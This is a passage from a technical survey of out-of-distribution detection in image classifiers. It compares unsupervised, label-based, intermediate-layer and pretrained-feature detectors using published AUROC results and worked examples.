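|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, maximum softmax probability | 0.708, 88% | 0.692, 89% | 0.788, 81% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 0.550, 95% | 0.527, 94% | 0.644, 89% |
| Rotation prediction, nearest-neighbour distance | 0.461, 96% | 0.511, 95% | 0.497, 95% |
| Diffusion reconstruction | 0.547, 94% | 0.538, 94% | 0.529, 94% |
| CLIPN, one of three scores | 0.442, 98% | 0.811, 57% | 0.849, 54% |

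The methods trained without labels were close to guessing on expressions and cars. With SimCLR features trained on faces, the nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of only 0.520 on unknown expressions. The same features and score reached 0.997 when distinguishing faces from CIFAR-10 pictures, so a test with CIFAR-10 pictures alone would have made this detector look almost perfect.

Labels did not solve the problem either. The ordinary classifier ranked unknown images better, but it still accepted 88% of unknown expressions as known.

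CLIPN's results depend on the captions in its training data. Many pictures in that data were captioned with the make and model of a car, and CLIPN did well on cars. Pictures captioned "angry" often showed something other than a human face, such as a clenched fist, and none of CLIPN's three scores exceeded an AUROC of 0.587 on facial expressions.

The failures are less severe when the known and unknown classes look very different. When Yang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 in the same way, SimCLR reached an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.853 for the ordinary classifier. Matching copies of the same image requires many of the features that distinguish an airplane from a dog.

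The benchmark measures the whole detector, so an AUROC near 0.5 may mean only that the distance scores fail to use the class information. A linear probe for the expressions would help show whether the features contain that information.

### When labels help

In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Sun and Li (2024) instead studied how labels help detection. According to Yang and colleagues, Du, Sun and Li's theory supports the importance of labels but does not show that detection must fail without them. The two results are compatible, because labels can improve detection even where an unlabelled objective already gives useful features.

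Labels for known classes help most with a new class when the properties that separate the known classes also distinguish the new one. To separate happy faces from sad ones, a network has to look at the mouth and eyebrows, which also change when a person is angry. Labels for trucks and cars don't help in this way with dogs, and can even make the features lose information that an unlabelled objective would have kept.

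Yang and colleagues argue that a contrastive loss that also uses labels gives a more robust representation than classification alone, and they suggest testing how few labels are enough to prevent label blindness. This approach still has limits, since the CIFAR-10 network that Sun and colleagues trained with such a loss failed to flag many CIFAR-100 images as unknown.

### Can any objective keep everything?

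No objective that discards information can be safe for every possible unknown class. Yang and colleagues cite the 2020 "no free generalization" theorem by Marco Federici and colleagues, which states that if one representation contains less information about the input than another, the fuller one can always predict some label that the smaller one cannot. A designer can choose which labels these are likely to be but cannot eliminate them.

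An invertible network avoids this problem because it discards no information, but the same is true of using the raw image. In either case, the detector must determine from known data alone which of thousands of varying quantities should make an input count as unknown. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had trouble with reversible networks on larger images, and CROSR's uncompressed branches made detection worse.

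A useful objective therefore has to reflect an assumption about what future unknown inputs will be like. Outlier exposure does this through its example images, and contrastive learning through the choice of alterations. If the unknown inputs will be new classes of the same kind as the known ones, a designer can test the assumption in advance by leaving some known classes out of training, as the adjacent benchmark does.

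## Can the information be taken from earlier layers or from another network?

A detector can use features from the classifier's earlier layers, where training has discarded less information, or from another network trained on broader data, so it does not have to rely on the penultimate layer or on a new training objective.

### Why earlier layers hold more but are harder to use

Each stage of a network computes its output from the output of the stage before it, so it can lose information about the input but cannot add any. The best possible test on an early stage is therefore at least as good as the best possible test on the penultimate layer. Early filters are also less specialized, because many classes share the same edges and textures.

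Extra information is not enough to make a better detector. If it were, no layer could do better than the raw image. The first group of layers in the CIFAR version of ResNet-18 outputs 64 grids of 32 × 32 values, or 65,536 numbers. Much of the variation in them comes from the object's position, the lighting and the background. In the earlier example of an unknown input shifted by 5 in a single direction, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.71 with 512 directions. With 65,536 directions, its AUROC would be only 0.52.

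Detectors therefore usually compress an early layer first, for example by averaging each grid. This reduces the 65,536 numbers to 64 but discards the spatial arrangement.

### A detector on an early layer

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) averaged the absolute values in each feature map of one early layer and fitted a one-class support vector machine to these averages for the training images. With a 44-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this detector accepted 8% of TinyImageNet pictures as known, compared with 36% for the maximum softmax probability. For pictures of house numbers, the rates were 4% and 21%.

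To choose the layer, the researchers fitted a detector to each candidate and kept the layer whose detector made the fewest errors on a collection of unknown images. The thirteenth residual layer was best for all four collections they tried with this network. The choice depended on the known data, since the ninth layer was best when the same architecture was trained on CIFAR-100.

None of the unknown inputs came from the same source as the CIFAR pictures, and the researchers had shrunk several of the collections to 32 × 32 pixels. Early layers respond to texture and sharpness, so the detector may have relied partly on traces of the shrinking. Using CIFAR-100 pictures as unknown inputs for the CIFAR-10 network would have been a stricter test.

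### The best layer in hindsight

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much a detector could gain from the right choice of layer. They applied the energy formula to the outputs a₁, a₂, … of each layer l:

E_l(x) = −log(exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + …)

For a hidden layer, this is roughly the negative of the largest activation, which has no direct connection to the classes. For each collection of unknown images, they then picked the layer with the highest AUROC. That choice requires knowing which images are unknown, so the result shows what is possible, but the method is not a usable detector.

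They also combined the energies of all the layers into one vector and used three standard methods to compare it with the vectors of the training images. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits | 0.864 | 0.918 | 0.895 | 0.893 |
| Best hidden layer, chosen in hindsight | 0.882 | 0.985 | 0.935 | 0.921 |
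| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 0.660 | 0.943 | 0.933 | 0.637 |
| All layers, nearest neighbours | 0.837 | 0.896 | 0.875 | 0.860 |
| All layers, reconstruction error | 0.804 | 0.883 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

Every combination had a lower average than the logits alone. The Mahalanobis distance over all layers helped with house numbers and textures but did much worse on CIFAR-100 and scene photographs.

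The hindsight scores are also optimistic because the analysis reversed the score for layers in which unknown images had lower energy than known ones. An AUROC of 0.10 therefore counted as 0.90. With 42 layers and two directions, each collection had 84 chances to produce a high score.

Even with this advantage, hidden layers did not reliably detect new classes that resembled the known ones. Guglielmo and Masana tested three types of network on four training sets. The best hidden layer beat the logits in ten of the twelve far-OOD comparisons but in only six of the twelve near-OOD comparisons. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, switching from the logits to the best hidden layer lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 0.909 to 0.794.

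Hidden layers were much better than the logits for detecting changes in image quality. For CIFAR-10 pictures with altered brightness, the AUROC for separating them from the originals was 0.565 with the logits and 0.830 with the best hidden layer. This is useful for spotting a faulty camera, but a detector meant to find only new classes should accept these pictures.

### Training the earlier layers

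Guglielmo and Masana also tried to make the choice of layer less important by training many layers to detect unknown inputs. For each hidden convolutional layer, they added a loss of

max(0, E_l(x) + 25)² for a known image, and max(0, −7 − E_l(x))² for an outside image

averaged over the images of each kind. The loss pushes the energy of known images below −25 and that of outside images above −7. The outside images came from ImageNet.

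On far-OOD sets, the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 networks was 0.849 with the logits of an ordinary network, 0.904 with its best hidden layer and 0.985 with the added loss. For CIFAR-100 networks, the three figures were 0.679, 0.870 and 0.941. With the added loss, classification accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.8% to 50.1% on CIFAR-100.

The ordinary networks had trained without outside images, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from using hidden layers. Training only the logits on the same outside images, as in outlier exposure, would have separated the effect of the hidden layers from that of the images. The researchers left out near-OOD results because one of the near-OOD sets, TinyImageNet, comes from ImageNet.

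### Better accuracy under shift is not better detection

*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) provides stronger evidence about what earlier layers contain. However, it tested whether a classifier still recognizes known classes when the data change, not whether it can detect unknown inputs.

Researchers froze trained networks, fitted a linear classifier to each layer using labelled images from the changed distribution, and compared the best intermediate layer with the penultimate one. For ResNets, the classifier on the intermediate layer was 16.8 percentage points more accurate on coloured digits whose colours no longer matched the classes as they had in training, and 6.3 points more accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. For vision transformers, the gains were only 1.1 and 1.3 points. Nonlinear probes and tests that controlled for the number of features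 gave similar results, so the earlier layers contained class information that was harder to recover from the penultimate layer.

The gains did not always require labels from the changed distribution. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Uselis and Oh fitted the linear classifiers only to the original training data. For the group of people classified least accurately, accuracy was 56% with the penultimate layer and 82% with the best intermediate layer. They still needed images from the changed distribution to choose that layer.

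To explain this, they measured how far test images lie from training images at each layer:

sensitivity = |1 − (mean squared distance from test to training images) / (mean squared distance among training images)|

For groups that were rare in the training data, sensitivity was highest at the penultimate layer, so a distance score there may reject more people from these groups, even though their classes are known. A more stable layer helps a classifier recognize unfamiliar examples of a known class, but it may hurt a detector that relies on distance. So much else varies in an early layer that a change may barely affect the average distance, even when the layer contains more information about that change.

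### Choosing and combining layers with known data alone

Older detectors computed a distance score for each layer and combined the scores in a weighted sum, α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …, with the weights fitted to examples of unknown inputs. Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn that such weights suit the examples used to fit them, and that the detector can miss other kinds of unknown input.

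Their alternative uses only known data. At each layer, it measures how far an image's features extend in the direction of the class averages, giving more weight to classes to which the network assigns higher probability. The rescaled measurements, one per layer, form what they call the image's trajectory. The final score is the inner product of this trajectory with the average trajectory of the training images, and a low score marks the image as unusual.

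On a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, using the whole trajectory instead of the penultimate layer alone raised the average AUROC over four collections from 0.905 to 0.924. The AUROC rose from 0.907 to 0.975 for textures but fell from 0.952 to 0.928 for the nature photographs of iNaturalist. Standard outlier detectors applied to the same trajectories scored between 0.801 and 0.870, worse than the penultimate layer alone.

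An inner product is a weighted sum, so it can miss an odd trajectory. Suppose the average trajectory over three layers is (0.5, 0.6, 0.8). An image with those values scores 1.25, and so does an image with (0.9, 0.6, 0.55), because its high value at the first layer makes up for its low value at the last.

More recent methods select layers automatically. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) uses an entropy criterion to find complementary layers of a pretrained model, and reports gains of up to 10% on far-OOD benchmarks and more than 7% on near-OOD ones. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) compares an image with the prototypes of known classes at several layers, and reports AUROC gains of up to 4.41%. These figures describe favourable cases, so they give little indication of how often the extra layers make detection worse.

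In medical imaging, which layers are useful depends on the kind of scan. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) studied UniMedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text. The method converts each layer's output into the space the model uses to compare images with text, then scores how well the image matches descriptions of the known classes. It uses the scores of known images to choose a set of layers, which always includes the final layer.

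Known images can show that two layers respond to different things, but they cannot show which layer's response will reveal a future unknown input. Always keeping the final layer limits the harm from choosing a bad layer, but does not help with the choice.

### Features shaped by more distinctions

Every layer of a classifier still depends on what that classifier learned. A network trained on broader data may have had to learn distinctions that a small set of classes does not require. Identifying one of 21,000 equally common classes, roughly the number in ImageNet-21k, takes about 14.4 bits, compared with 3.3 for ten classes. A network that has learned to tell dogs from cats can still separate them when a later user's known classes include only cats.

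Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that pretraining can improve detection by a large margin. With CIFAR-100 as known data and CIFAR-10 as unknown inputs, vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k raised the AUROC from 0.85, the best earlier result, to 0.96. On a genomics benchmark, transformers with unsupervised pretraining raised it from 0.66 to 0.77.

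One example image from each unknown class raised the CIFAR result further, to 0.987, and ten per class raised it to 0.995. Much of the remaining error therefore came from not knowing which differences mattered. But a user can supply examples only of classes they anticipate, so these figures do not apply to unexpected ones.

### Frozen features as a detector

*Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023) leaves the pretrained network unchanged. Its method, GROOD, takes features from CLIP's image encoder and fits two simple classifiers to the known classes. One is a linear probe, which gives a logit for each class. The other measures the distance d to each class average and converts it to a similarity, 1/(1 + d).

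The linear probe was usually better at detecting new classes from the same source as the known ones, because it finds directions that separate the classes. The distance was usually better when the unknown images also came from a different setting. GROOD fits a two-dimensional Gaussian to the probe's score and the distance for each known class, then compares its density with that of a very broad Gaussian representing unknown inputs. It sets a separate threshold for each class so that, if the Gaussians fit, it wrongly rejects the same share of images from every class. This keeps the detector from rejecting nearly all images of one class, such as cats, while performing well on average.

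With CIFAR-10 as known data, GROOD accepted almost no house numbers, textures or scene photographs, but it accepted 13% of CIFAR-100 images. The next table shows harder tests, in which the known and unknown classes mostly come from the same collection. It compares GROOD with the largest logit of the classifiers that Vaze and colleagues trained on the known classes. Where a cell has two AUROCs, the first is for unknown classes that differ clearly from the known ones, and the second is for those that resemble them.

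| Known and unknown classes | Trained classifier | GROOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six known and four unknown | 0.936 | 0.978 |
| TinyImageNet, 20 known and 180 unknown | 0.830 | 0.942 |
| House numbers, six known digits and four unknown | 0.971 | 0.761 |
| Bird species | 0.883, 0.793 | 0.917, 0.728 |
| Car models | 0.940, 0.822 | 0.897, 0.852 |
| Aircraft variants | 0.907, 0.823 | 0.784, 0.542 |

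CLIP's features separate house numbers from other photographs almost perfectly, but they are much worse at separating one digit from another. Vojíř and colleagues attribute this to the neighbouring digits that appear in many of the house-number images. CLIP was trained on many images that contain text, so every visible digit affects its features, whereas a classifier trained on the house-number images learns to focus on the middle digit.

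GROOD's result on similar aircraft variants is close to guessing. It also identified the known variants with only 70.8% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for the trained classifier. The researchers note that some variants differ in properties such as production year, which may not change the plane's shape. But the trained classifier still reached 0.823, so the pictures contain some usable evidence. Broad training covers many distinctions but may miss the small ones that a specialist needs.

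### How fine-tuning changes pretrained features

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained network on the known classes. This can teach the network these small distinctions, but it can also damage features that the new training data do not use. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves that, with good pretrained features, fine-tuning does worse than a linear probe in directions that the training data do not cover.

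To see how this happens, suppose a pretrained network computes a single feature, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. A new head multiplies the feature by v, which starts at 0.5, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example.

A linear probe changes only v, raising it to 1, which gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until v·b₁ = 1. With small steps on the squared error, it stops at v = 0.83 and b₁ = 1.20. The weight b₂ stays at 1 because the examples give it no gradient, so the network's output for (0, 1) is 0.83 instead of 1.

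The feature now also responds only 83% as strongly to x₂ as to x₁, where before it responded equally to both. An unknown input that differs in x₂ therefore stands out less from the variation in x₁. Fitting the linear probe before fine-tuning avoids the problem in this example, because v already equals 1 when fine-tuning starts and no error remains to change b₁. In the paper's experiments, this order gave better accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. But those experiments measured accuracy rather than detection, and the effect on detection in real networks could be larger or smaller.

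Some effects of pretraining remain after fine-tuning. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detection scores on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers. On VGG-13, energy and the largest logit were among the best scores for near-OOD inputs, while scores based on class averages and decision boundaries did better as the inputs became more distant. On the transformers, the best group at every range of distance included scores based on residuals or reconstruction errors, such as ViM.

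The transformers were also much less collapsed. The mismatch between weight rows and class averages was 0.85 to 1.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13. The researchers suggest that remnants of pretraining survive in the fine-tuned features, though they call this explanation exploratory. A residual score could detect such remnants. Because the two groups of networks differ in architecture as well as training, the comparison cannot show that pretraining is the cause.

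It also offers no dependable rule for choosing a score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor to recommend scores from measures of neural collapse, without using any unknown images. When they moved it from VGG-13 to ResNet-18, the gap between its recommendations and the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap left by always using the strongest single score. On fine-tuned transformers, its recommendations were about as good as a random list of the same length.

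For text, *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) concludes that pretrained language models are nearly perfect at detecting text from another domain, even without fine-tuning. This is plausible because predicting words in varied text requires features for subject and style, which often differ between domains. Text from the same domain with a new meaning may be harder to detect. For example, a bank customer who asks for an unsupported service may write in the same style as other customers, so a model that separates domains well could still miss the request.

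### When pretraining already covers the unknown classes

A class missing from the classifier's training data may still be present in the pretraining data. *OODformer* (2021) built CIFAR classifiers from transformers pretrained on ImageNet and used resized ImageNet pictures as the unknown inputs. The same concern applies to the results of Fort and colleagues, because ImageNet-21k includes dogs, trucks and other objects that also appear in CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues' best networks on ImageNet-OOD had also been trained on the supposedly unknown classes.

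Whether this overlap matters depends on what the detector is for. It is an advantage for a factory that wants to reject ordinary objects its classifier was not built to recognize, because the pretrained network was trained on those objects. But the benchmark result is too optimistic for a laboratory that wants to notice a species or a defect nobody has recorded, because the pretrained network was not trained on it either.

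Overlap is hard to check for in models trained on web captions. OpenAI did not release CLIP's training images, so outside researchers cannot search them for a test class. They can only compare classes that often appear in captions with classes that rarely do, such as the car models and facial expressions in the CLIPN tests, and the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

### The cost of a second network

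Reading an earlier layer adds little computation, because the classifier already calculates that layer's output. Guglielmo and Masana point out that a detector could reject an image at an early layer and skip the rest of the network. A separate pretrained network can require far more computation than the classifier. The image encoder that GROOD uses has about 300 million weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18.

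GROOD also uses the pretrained features for classification, which avoids running two networks. This works well on CIFAR-10 but lowers accuracy by about 21 percentage points on aircraft, so a user there would probably need to keep the specialized classifier too. A separate detector may also miss a new variant that the specialized classifier's features would have revealed.
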